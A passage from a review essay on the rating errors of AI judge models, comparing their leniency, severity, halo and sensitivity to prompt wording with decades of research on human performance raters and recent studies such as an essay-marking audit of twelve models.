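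*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of prompt wording, fits this account. The researchers gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two versions of the same instruction. For example, a model might be asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. Because a model can give different answers to identical prompts, the researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings. They left out results where a model gave the same answer to repeated prompts less than 90% of the time.

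| Task | Answer | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Factual correctness | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Rewording thus disturbed ratings at least three times as much as two-way choices. Much of the gap arises because five categories offer more ways to disagree than two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, which is still the largest of the four, but not by much. Most of the ratings that disagreed on the full scale also differed by only one point.

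The benchmark's results show that a judge model's exact score depends partly on how the request is worded, but not that this is unique to models. People also answer differently when a question is reworded, and no human raters received these pairs of instructions.

### Whether the cause matters

One reply to the second view is that a remedy may work whatever caused the error. If a judge model always scores one point too high, subtracting a point fixes the scores, whether the extra point came from polite training text or a tendency to output the digit 4. Kusterer and Sliwka similarly point out that biased human ratings are still informative when the bias is predictable. Measuring the error requires even less knowledge of its cause, since a model average above the experts' average shows leniency whatever the reason.

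Their experiment also supports the reply. They expected supervisors who cared more about others, judging by how they divided money with a worker, to give more lenient ratings. These supervisors weren't more lenient, but they spent more time on the task and rated more accurately. So their theory of what causes leniency was at least partly wrong, but paying for accuracy still reduced it.

Steady bias should be easier to correct in judge models than in people. Supervisors in the experiment differed so much that subtracting an average bias would have left most of their errors in place. GPT-5-mini treated similar cases almost identically, so an employer could estimate any steady bias from a modest number of known cases and remove it.

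But this only works while the bias stays the same, and the evidence on wording and number preference suggests that it often won't. A correction estimated with one prompt may be wrong for another, and knowing the cause of the bias helps predict when. Asato and colleagues' results on helpfulness show what can go wrong without that knowledge, because their method corrected for a number preference that wasn't causing the bunching. A rival method in the same tests reweighted each model's scores to match the overall distribution of human scores, regardless of what caused the bias. On helpfulness, it left the average rank correlation at .13 and increased the squared error from 1.75 to 2.43.

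The cause matters most for remedies that work by changing a rater's motives. Some companies use calibration committees, in which supervisors review one another's ratings. Research that Kusterer and Sliwka cite suggests these committees reduce leniency, partly because supervisors who inflate ratings receive worse evaluations themselves. A panel of judge models can average out errors that its members don't share, but it doesn't reproduce this incentive, because the models don't face evaluations of their own.

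Other remedies have no human counterpart. Feldhus and colleagues read a judgement from a model's internal activity, before the model had turned it into a digit. On small sets of preference data, this worked better than the model's stated rating in four of the five models. For star ratings of reviews, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, worked better still. Reading internal activity requires access to the model's weights, so outside users of closed commercial models can't do this.

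## The case that rater-error measures say little about accuracy

The third view is that the usual indices don't measure error, so it hardly matters whether judge models share people's errors or have their own. Scores may be high because the responses are good, bunched because the responses are alike, or correlated because good qualities tend to occur together. Nobody can distinguish these cases from leniency, central tendency and halo without knowing what the scores should have been.

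The problem is clearest with halo. Suppose a user asks how to apply for a visa, and two of four responses invent a form that doesn't exist. The invention makes those responses less truthful and also less helpful, because the user will waste time looking for the form. If experts score the four responses 5, 5, 2 and 1 for truthfulness and 5, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, the scores correlate at .94, and all of that correlation is true halo. A judge model whose scores also correlate at .94 may have made no mistakes, while one whose scores correlate at .30 must have got some wrong, perhaps by rating a response with an invented form as helpful.

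### Four kinds of accuracy

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, defined accuracy for a set of judgements. (Psychologists usually cite the 1955 version.) Cronbach was studying how well people predict each other's answers to a questionnaire, but the same arithmetic works for ratings. It averages the squared differences between each score and the correct one, then splits that average into four components. Each component measures error, so a smaller number means a more accurate judge.

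The table applies the four components to judges A and B from the invented example in the first section. A "deviation" is how far the average for one response or one dimension is from the overall average. The "remainder" is what is left of a single score after subtracting the overall average and both deviations.

| Component | What the judge has to get right | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
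| Elevation | The general level of the scores | (judge's mean − reference mean)² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Differential elevation | Which responses are better overall | Average over responses of (judge's deviation − reference deviation)² | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which dimensions score higher overall | The same average, over dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Differential accuracy | The particular strengths and weaknesses of each response | Average over all scores of (judge's remainder − reference remainder)² | 0.53 | 0.49 |
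| Total | | | 1.67 | 1.80 |

Response 1 illustrates differential elevation. The experts' scores for it average 1.33 points above their overall mean, while A's average only 0.67 above A's own. The gap of 0.67 squares to 0.44, and averaging this with the squared gaps for the other four responses gives 0.13. Stereotype accuracy is zero because the experts and both judges each happen to give all three dimensions the same average. If A had scored brevity one point lower throughout, A's stereotype accuracy term would be 0.22. Response 3 illustrates differential accuracy. The experts scored its correctness 1.33 points above the response's own average, but A gave it 5 on all three dimensions and so missed that strength completely.

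A looks far worse than B on the halo index, with an average correlation of .75 against .33. Yet A's scores are slightly closer to the experts' overall, and A is clearly better at identifying which responses are good. A's halo somewhat lowers its differential accuracy, but B does hardly any better on that measure.

The component of accuracy that matters depends on what the ratings are for. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, links differential elevation to choosing someone for promotion, stereotype accuracy to planning training for a group, and differential accuracy to giving one employee useful feedback.

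Cronbach's algebra also led to a surprising defence of central tendency. Differential elevation depends on how widely the judge spreads the averages, how widely the true averages spread, and the correlation between the two:

differential elevation = (judge's spread)² + (true spread)² − 2 × correlation × judge's spread × true spread

The error is smallest when the judge's spread (standard deviation) equals the correlation times the true spread, so a judge who isn't very good at telling people apart should give them similar scores. Cronbach's example is a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a spread of about 16. Suppose the estimates correlate at .40 with the real values. If the teacher spreads them as widely as real IQs, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 17.5 points. Giving every pupil the average reduces it to 16. The best spread is .40 × 16, or 6.4,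 which reduces it to 14.7. An index of range restriction would flag this last set of estimates, even though it is the most accurate of the three. GPT-5-mini justifiably pulled its ratings of typists toward the average in much the same way.

### Where halo comes from

*Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations* (Tallarigo, 1988) summarises Cooper's influential 1981 account of halo. One source of halo is true halo, which Cooper expected to find a good deal of in job ratings because the behaviours that make up a job tend to be more alike than, say, personality traits. Another is systematic distortion, in which raters rely on their beliefs about which qualities go together and remember people as fitting those beliefs.

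Cooper tested for distortion by asking people how similar various dimensions of job performance were. In three studies, dimensions that people judged similar also tended to correlate in the ratings. The third study also had true scores, and the pattern of correlations in the ratings matched the pattern in the true scores at .89, compared with .55 for the similarity judgements. This suggests the raters had mostly reported actual performance. They had also scored each videotape straight after watching it, which, as Tallarigo points out, left little time for memory to distort the ratings.

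Several studies found that raters who showed more halo were slightly more accurate. Cooper's explanation was that a belief about which traits go together can be a useful shortcut. If clear speakers are usually well prepared, a rater who assumes so will usually be right.

Tallarigo's own experiment shows how much a finding of rater error can depend on having true scores. The 293 participants, nearly all psychology undergraduates, each watched four short lectures by actors and rated them on eight dimensions. Experts had already scored the lectures, and their scores served as the true scores. The students' ratings on different dimensions correlated strongly enough to look like a clear case of halo. But the experts' scores correlated at about .95, and 88% of the students were below the true figure for the lectures they had seen. Most students had therefore distinguished too much between dimensions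 compared with the experts. About half the students were lenient relative to the midpoint of the scale, but only about a quarter were lenient relative to the true scores.

These true scores are still only the average opinion of experts, who may also show halo. Tallarigo defends them, arguing that the experts had studied the tapes carefully and that their scores agreed well with the performance levels written into the scripts. Even so, .95 across eight dimensions is so high that a shared impression among the experts is hard to rule out.

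### How weakly the indices track accuracy

Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, pooled ten studies with a total sample of 1,096 to find out whether raters with worse error scores were less accurate. They correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, which means that error scores accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variance in accuracy.

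Murphy and Balzer also looked for conditions in which the indices work well, since an average can hide them, but found none. Even at the 90th percentile, the corrected correlation was only .11. They advised against using error measures as indirect indicators of accuracy. Borman's training experiments, as Dickinson describes them, fit this advice, since warning raters about halo and leniency reduced both errors without making the ratings more accurate.

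The low average could also arise because an ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Scores can be inaccurate because the dimensions correlate too little as well as too much, and these two kinds of inaccuracy would cancel out in the correlation. *Examination and Measurement of Halo Via Curvilinear Regression* reports evidence of such a curve. Tallarigo similarly found that students whose correlations were further from the true figure, in either direction, were less accurate on two of the four components. These findings support the idea that halo error matters, but they don't help anyone who lacks true scores, because only true scores show where the middle of the curve is.

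Comparing a rater's correlations with true halo can also mislead. According to *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, a rater can be influenced by a general impression and still show lower correlations than the true scores do, because ordinary mistakes pull correlations down. Suppose the true scores on two dimensions correlate at .95, and a rater's scores on each dimension correlate at .80 with the true scores. If the rater's mistakes are independent, the two sets of ratings will correlate at .95 × .80 × .80, or about .61. A general impression might raise this to .80, which is a considerable halo effect, but subtracting .95 from .80 gives −.15, which looks like negative halo. Some of Tallarigo's 88% may have been in this position.

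### The call for a moratorium

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. They reviewed the beliefs behind these indices and concluded that every one was wrong or problematic. The beliefs were that halo is common, that it is a rater error with a true part and an illusory part, that a general impression causes it and inflates correlations, and that it does harm.

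The evidence is mixed on whether halo is a stable property of the rater. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, found that a rater's halo error on one occasion was a poor guide to their halo error on the next. Its stability was .20 when the behaviour changed, .18 when the people changed too, and moderate only when raters saw the same performances again. But Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors in the Judgment of Human Performance*, had 146 students rate videotaped performances in two jobs, and found that their halo and range restriction were reasonably consistent from one job to the other, though their leniency was not.

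Ratings also don't follow true halo closely. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, only extreme differences in the true correlations between dimensions produced reliable differences in the raters' correlations. If raters' correlations hardly change, then the difference between them and the true correlations mostly reflects which performances the researcher chose.

Halo is also hard to remove statistically afterwards. One proposed method subtracts the overall evaluation from each specific rating, but *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* argues that this inevitably removes some real differences too. In the visa example, the subtraction would cancel much of the penalty that an invented form deserves on both dimensions.

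The moratorium covers only applied research, where true scores are normally missing. Murphy and colleagues wanted further work that separates actual halo errors from apparent ones. The problem they describe doesn't affect an experiment like the one by Malberg and colleagues, which adds an irrelevant remark and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Judge models and known answers

Researchers have begun to evaluate judge models with reliability statistics borrowed from human testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns that readers can mistake a property of the texts being scored for a property of the judge. One recent paper Zhu discusses took low reliability as a sign that a model couldn't serve as a judge, although reliability also depends on the texts. One statistic Zhu examined, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no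 checklist vary together. A high value is supposed to indicate reliable measurement, but the correlation between items that raises KR-20 is counted as an error in a halo index.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each from a random selection of ten statements on a checklist, so the correct verdict on every statement was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged which statements each answer contained. It gave usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was .5223 for the model's verdicts and .5231 for the answer key. A perfect judge would therefore also have had a KR-20 of about .52, so this mediocre value does not show that the model was unreliable.

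KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. When Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% in simulations and varied only the set of answers, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% scored almost the same (.451 and .457) because the worse judge rated a more varied set. The close match on the real answers was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about .470, but Haiku's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which raised it.

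Zhu recommends reporting two error rates against known answers. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the statements they lacked (the false-accept rate) and missed 0.1% of the statements they contained (the false-reject rate). These rates show the direction of the error, and breaking them down by checklist line shows where to act, since five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. The exact rates probably won't carry over to other tasks, because Zhu tested only one model and the answers repeated the checklist statements word for word, which makes them easier to judge than real responses.

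The results also show that the third view needs qualifying. Haiku's totals were 0.46 points out of ten too high. This is leniency measured against true scores, and its square is the elevation component of Cronbach's accuracy measure. The view's objection applies only to indices calculated from the ratings alone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test judge models without needing a true score for every text. They edit a text and check whether the verdict stays the same when the edit is irrelevant, such as a change of format or word order, and whether it changes when the edit alters the quality being judged. Both checks are necessary, because a judge that gives every text the same score would pass the first.

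The quality being graded was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Changing "older men" to "adults" in "The drug may lower blood pressure in older men" makes the claim wider, and changing "may lower" to "lowers" makes it firmer. Three people checked whether each pair differed in this way, without knowing which version was the edit. Seven judge models then graded the claims, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using cut-offs at which each model ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

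On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones, so they would have scored very well in a study that tested only for irrelevant influences. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did so after 9.3%. The models changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3%) than when it made one firmer (26.2%). All seven are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better. Some misses may also come from the method, since a model's assessment can shift slightly without its verdict crossing a cut-off.

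### Ratings without a right answer

The third view requires true scores, which don't exist for many preferences. No answer key can settle which of two condolence letters is better, for example. Developers often use people's choices instead, but agreement with people is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of people's choices between chatbot responses, where guessing would match 50%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the data are flawed or people really do choose largely by length. Either way, a judge model could agree with people about two-thirds of the time without understanding either response.

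Indices calculated from ratings alone are still useful, mainly for ruling judges out. If a judge model gives every letter a 4, its scores can't help anyone choose between the letters, whatever they deserve. If two models score the same letters a full point apart on the same scale, at least one of them is inaccurate. Murphy and Balzer's result doesn't contradict this, because a near-zero correlation among ordinary raters is weak evidence about such extreme cases. But the indices can't show that a judge is accurate, since one with a reasonable spread and modest correlations may be scoring at random.

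Developers can also run checks that don't require a true score. Zhu suggests testing whether verdicts stay the same when the instruction is reworded, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, though a judge can be consistent and wrong. Editing the letters tests more than consistency, because developers can know how an edit should affect a score without knowing the correct score. Misspelling the dead person's name makes a letter worse, and widening the margins shouldn't raise its score for warmth.

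However, edits work only where people agree about what has changed. Chen and colleagues planned to include elaborations, such as a phrase explaining a term, as irrelevant edits, but had to drop them because the three readers agreed on them only 40% of the time. The readers disagreed largely about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims.

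## Whether judge models are lenient or severe

Judge models as a group are not consistently lenient or severe, and the same model can be lenient on one task and severe on another. Most of the evidence so far has pointed to leniency. GPT-5-mini overrated weak job applications, and five judge models scored merchant risk assessments higher than payments experts did. But Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay marking found that 11 of 12 judge models were severe, some by a wide margin.

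### How the audit worked

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses, the analyses and the rules for deciding each question before collecting the main data. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder to pick a hypothesis that suits the results. The record is weaker than it could be because Sunkavalli controlled the files and uploaded a copy to a public registry only after collecting the data.

The judges marked the 977 Brazilian practice essays and 1,400 English ones, 2,377 in all. Sunkavalli took the English essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a collection the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012, using 350 from each of four writing tasks. The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. They included five pairs of older and newer models, so that Sunkavalli could see what happens when a developer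 replaces a model with a newer version.

Every judge marked each essay several times, and the project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so Sunkavalli checked for changes by having the judges mark the same 12 essays at three points during the study, with randomness set to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English stages, so only 11 judges marked the English essays.

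The human scores were more reliable for English than for Portuguese. Two trained raters had independently marked each ASAP essay. The Brazilian scores came from websites that correct students' practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. The Brazilian data are therefore good evidence of how much the judge models differ from one another, but weaker evidence of how far each one is from a sound human standard.

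### A wide spread that correlation misses

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, averaging 30 points above the human scores on the 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points below them. The two differ by 219 points, which is more than one 40-point step on each of the five competencies. A different human reference would shift all twelve severity figures equally, so this gap would not change.

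On the English essays, all 11 judges averaged below the trained raters on all four tasks. The most lenient and most severe judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1%. A group of 11 will usually contain more extreme members than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was 8 to 15 times that implied by the trained pair's scores, although one pair per task is weak evidence of how much trained raters vary. The models also used a condensed version of the official scoring guides and had no practice with them.

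Differences of this size matter wherever there is a pass mark. On one English task with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, Sunkavalli counted the essays that the second trained rater passed but a judge model failed. These were between 11% and 86% of all essays, depending on the judge. The first trained rater failed essays that the second had passed in 4% of all cases.

Yet all twelve judges looked about equally good by the usual test, correlation with human scores. Their correlations ranged from .47 to .56 for the Brazilian essays. An invented example with two judges, C and D, shows why correlation does not measure severity.

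| Essay | Reference | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 560 | 360 |
| 2 | 560 | 520 | 320 |
| 3 | 640 | 760 | 560 |
| 4 | 760 | 720 | 520 |
| Mean | 600 | 640 | 440 |
| Correlation with reference | | .74 | .74 |

Judge D gives every essay 200 points less than judge C. This difference doesn't affect a correlation, because calculating one starts with subtracting each judge's mean from that judge's scores. After that subtraction, each essay has the same score from both judges. Essay 1, for example, is 80 points below the mean for both. With a pass mark of 600, however, C passes the same two essays as the reference, while D fails all four.

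Researchers who study essay marking often report quadratic weighted kappa instead, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is a poor guide to a judge's severity because other errors also lower it. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.5 was more severe than Qwen3-32B (127 points against 55) but had a higher kappa (.36 against .24).

### New versions and the ranking of judges

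Each of the five changes of version altered severity on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

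The changes go in different directions, even within the Sonnet line. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 from one year to the next would see marks fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. All the models ran on one hosting service, so the shifts could come partly from the software that runs them.

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, stayed the same. But kappa changed clearly in four of the five cases. With the change to Sonnet 4.6, kappa fell from .36 to .25 while the correlation with human scores rose from .51 to .53, so anyone monitoring only correlation would have mistaken the new version for a slight improvement.

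If severity lowers kappa, correcting for it might change which judge ranks highest. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa with and without the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only .029. When Sunkavalli randomly shuffled the corrections among the judges, the largest reversal exceeded .107 about 5% of the time, so a real effect would have had to be at least that large to be distinguishable from chance.

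The audit therefore found no evidence that severity reorders judges, but the test was not very sensitive. The twelve kappas ranged from .18 to .38, and the threshold of .107 is more than half that range. Smaller reversals remain possible and could change which of two similar judges a developer picks.

### Studies that report leniency

Other researchers have described judge models as lenient, but in one case that label depends entirely on what the models are compared with. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten models score 120 short texts by 30 American college students learning Chinese. Two certified exam raters scored the same texts from 0 to 6, and one of them gave the models guidance and scored examples. For overall scores, the Rasch analysis put ChatGPT 3.5 at −0.37 logits (lenient), OpenAI's o1 at 0.50 and Gemini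 2.0 at 1.25 (both severe).

Zero in this analysis is the average severity of all twelve raters, ten of which were models. The two experts were at −0.81 and −0.20. Relative to their midpoint, about −0.5, every model was severe, including ChatGPT 3.5. Both experts were also more lenient than all ten models on the combined scores for task completion, delivery and language use. These results agree with the audit's, although the study is small and the models are now old. The experts differed by 0.6 logits in severity on the overall scores, so trained raters aren't always as uniform as the ASAP pairs.

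Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, found clear leniency. In their study, 187 science teachers watched three classroom videos and wrote what they noticed, first about the students' ideas and then about how the teacher in the video responded to them. Three trained people and GPT-4 marked each answer 1 or 0. GPT-4's prompt contained the rubric and three marked examples.

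GPT-4 was about 1.2 logits more lenient than the average human rater on the first task and 6.1 logits more lenient on the second. By these estimates, an answer with a 10% chance of earning the mark from a typical human rater would have about a 26% chance with GPT-4 on the first task and a 98% chance on the second. It seems more likely that GPT-4 applied the second rubric differently from the human raters than that it was generally lenient, which should produce similar gaps on both tasks. The second rubric takes more interpretation because it assesses how well a teacher responds to students. An older kind of scoring program, trained on human-marked answers, was stricter than all three human raters on both tasks, so machine scoring isn't inherently lenient.

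More recent models also showed some leniency relative to native-speaker graders in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026). Five judges graded responses to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, using rubrics that gave points for correct content and deducted points for errors. No judge graded responses from its own developer's models. On average, GPT-5.4 scored responses lower than the human experts did, by 1.1% of the available points. The other four judges scored them higher: Grok 4.3 by 2.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1% and Qwen Plus by 6.6%. These biases are modest compared with the judges' average absolute error, which was between 10% and 13% of the available points.

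The design of the rubrics also favoured this result. Experts wrote a deduction only for a mistake they had already found in that response, so on those items a judge could only agree with the expert or be more generous. One response about slang names for Iraqi banknotes earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26, for a score of −70%. A judge that overlooked two of its 4-point errors would have given it −49%.

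Abdoli and colleagues concluded that the experts differed too, with the Egyptians grading more leniently than the Iraqis. Only one expert graded each response. Part of their evidence is that the experts recorded invented facts 1.7 times as often for the Iraqi questions as for the Egyptian ones, but recorded misattributions of terms and customs about 117 times as often. Any grader would count an invented fact as an error, but a strict grader will record many small misattributions that a lenient one lets pass.

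Leniency is easier to establish when a task has a definite outcome. *OSReward* (2026), for example, tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Across all the judges combined, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, but a minority, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model, were also strict enough to reject many successful attempts.

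### Whether stronger models are harsher

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Models that received higher scores tended to give lower scores to others, with a correlation of −.685. The scores models received seem a fair guide to their ability, at least on factual questions, since they correlated at .90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test with known answers.

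Leaving out self-ratings produces part of the negative correlation. The best model never scores the best set of answers, because those are its own. Its average rating would therefore be slightly lower than everyone else's even if all 12 models judged identically. Because there are only 12 models, Margalit and colleagues treat the result as describing only this group.

The audit doesn't support a general rule either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more severe than the version before it, but Nova 2 Lite was much more lenient than Nova Lite. Nova Lite was the second most severe judge on the Brazilian essays and had the lowest agreement with human scores, so more severe judges don't necessarily agree better with human raters.

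In the peer-rating study, correcting for judge severity with a statistical model that separated it from answer quality moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. Such a small effect is expected when almost the same panel scores every model, because a harsh judge then lowers nearly every model's average by a similar amount.

### Severity among human labellers

People who label AI outputs also differ in severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained on human preferences, other models and human writers.

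Most of the raters seldom used the lower scores. Three were consistently more lenient than the rest, three were mostly more severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate, with kappas between .31 and .50.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model to remove the effects of individual raters. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the summarising models, and the best model trained on human preferences ranked third. After the correction, two models trained on human preferences ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Their explanation is that unusually severe raters had scored the better of these two.

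The new ranking warrants caution. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries, so the corrected scores may not share a common zero. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, which should have spread the severe raters fairly evenly across the sources. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and it gives stronger evidence that the raters differed than of which model was best.

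Their paper cites research that found no widespread rater effects at large testing organisations, which employ experienced raters, train them and check their work. AI developers often rely on temporary workers with less training. The audit's most striking comparison was between judge models and trained essay raters, who may be among the most uniform human raters. Judge models might look less unusual beside the people who normally produce preference labels, but a fair test would need both groups to rate the same outputs.

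### Why the direction changes

The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was lenient on one task and severe on another. In Zhu's checklist study, it overscored science answers by 0.46 points out of ten. In the audit, it was the most severe judge of the English essays, with scores averaging 31% of the score range below those of the trained raters.

The two tasks can lead to different mistakes. A judge that checks whether an answer contains a statement, or whether an agent has finished a job, is lenient whenever it overlooks a gap. A judge that marks an essay can be severe by counting faults that a person would ignore. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some support for this, citing earlier research that found language models score essays lower than people do and penalise minor errors that people discount.

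The rubric affects how lenient a judge is, even when the task stays the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording an English rubric changed it much more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. By comparison, turning off the models' randomness moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, also found that telling models to act as harsh graders shifted their marks on a computer vision exam.

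Model generation explains some of the differences, since a single update can change severity by more than 100 points, but not the overall pattern. Researchers already found severe essay marking in 2024, and four of the five recent models in the Arabic study were lenient.

The choice of reference can also reverse a result, as it did for ChatGPT 3.5 in Jiao and colleagues' study and for one of the merchant risk judges in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*.

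Whether a judge looks lenient or severe may also depend on the quality of the responses. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes a study by Wetzler and colleagues in which machines marked weak psychology essays more leniently than instructors did, and strong ones more harshly. A judge with this pattern will look lenient on a batch of poor responses and severe on a batch of good ones, even if its way of scoring hasn't changed between them.

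## Whether judge models show more halo than the responses justify

It is easy to show that a judge model's scores for correctness, clarity and other qualities usually rise and fall together, but this isn't enough to show halo. Researchers also have to establish that the scores correlate more than the responses justify, and that this excess is greater than in human raters' scores. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim, at least for some models, but no convincing evidence for the second.

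### Four scores in one answer

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single answer. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and consistency is whether the summary's facts match the article. A well-organised summary can still name the wrong winner of an election, so the two scores should often differ. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human experts.

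The experts' correlation of .315 probably understates the real one, because disagreement between raters lowers correlations. Their agreement was .659 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. If we treat this as the approximate reliability of both sets of scores, the corrected correlation is .315/.659, or about .48. The experts also gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and this narrow range lowers the correlation further. Even so, true halo is very unlikely to explain a correlation of .979.

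Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave much higher consistency scores after high coherence scores, and they call this an anchoring effect. But halo would produce the same pattern, because the two scores would match just as closely if GPT-4 had based both on one overall impression of the summary.

Changing the order of the scores can help separate anchoring from halo. If earlier scores distort later ones, the model should score a dimension less accurately when it comes later, but if one impression influences every score, the order should matter little. Stureborg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 by moving coherence from first place to fourth. Its rank correlation with the experts' scores was .400 in first place, .391 in second, .359 in third and .368 in fourth. This suggests some anchoring, but the decline is small and comes from a different model, so it can't show how much of GPT-4's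 .979 was due to anchoring and how much to halo.

### Criteria that collapse into one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a similar pattern in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by preference. A judge model compares each chatbot's responses to 500 difficult questions with those of a fixed baseline model. They had four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, compare the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict in the same answer. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation was still above .93 for most pairs of criteria.

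Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges failed to distinguish the criteria. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that language models often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. But the benchmark Feuer and colleagues used has no human scores on the five criteria, so nobody can tell how much of the correlation is true halo.

A large part of the correlation between criteria could have arisen without halo. The chatbots ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. OPT-125M would lose to GPT-4 on almost any criterion, and such a wide range of ability produces high correlations even with a perfect judge. The prompt also linked some criteria. It told the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and it counted following the user's style instructions as part of correctness.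 A judge that followed the prompt exactly would therefore have given somewhat correlated scores.

A single impression also doesn't explain all the results, because it would make the criterion scores predict the overall verdict almost perfectly. The scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% in DeepSeek's when it didn't reason first. Part of the DeepSeek figure may arise because the researchers couldn't extract a score from about 13% of its judgements and counted these as ties. But many of its verdicts must also have been influenced by something other than the five criteria or an impression common to them.

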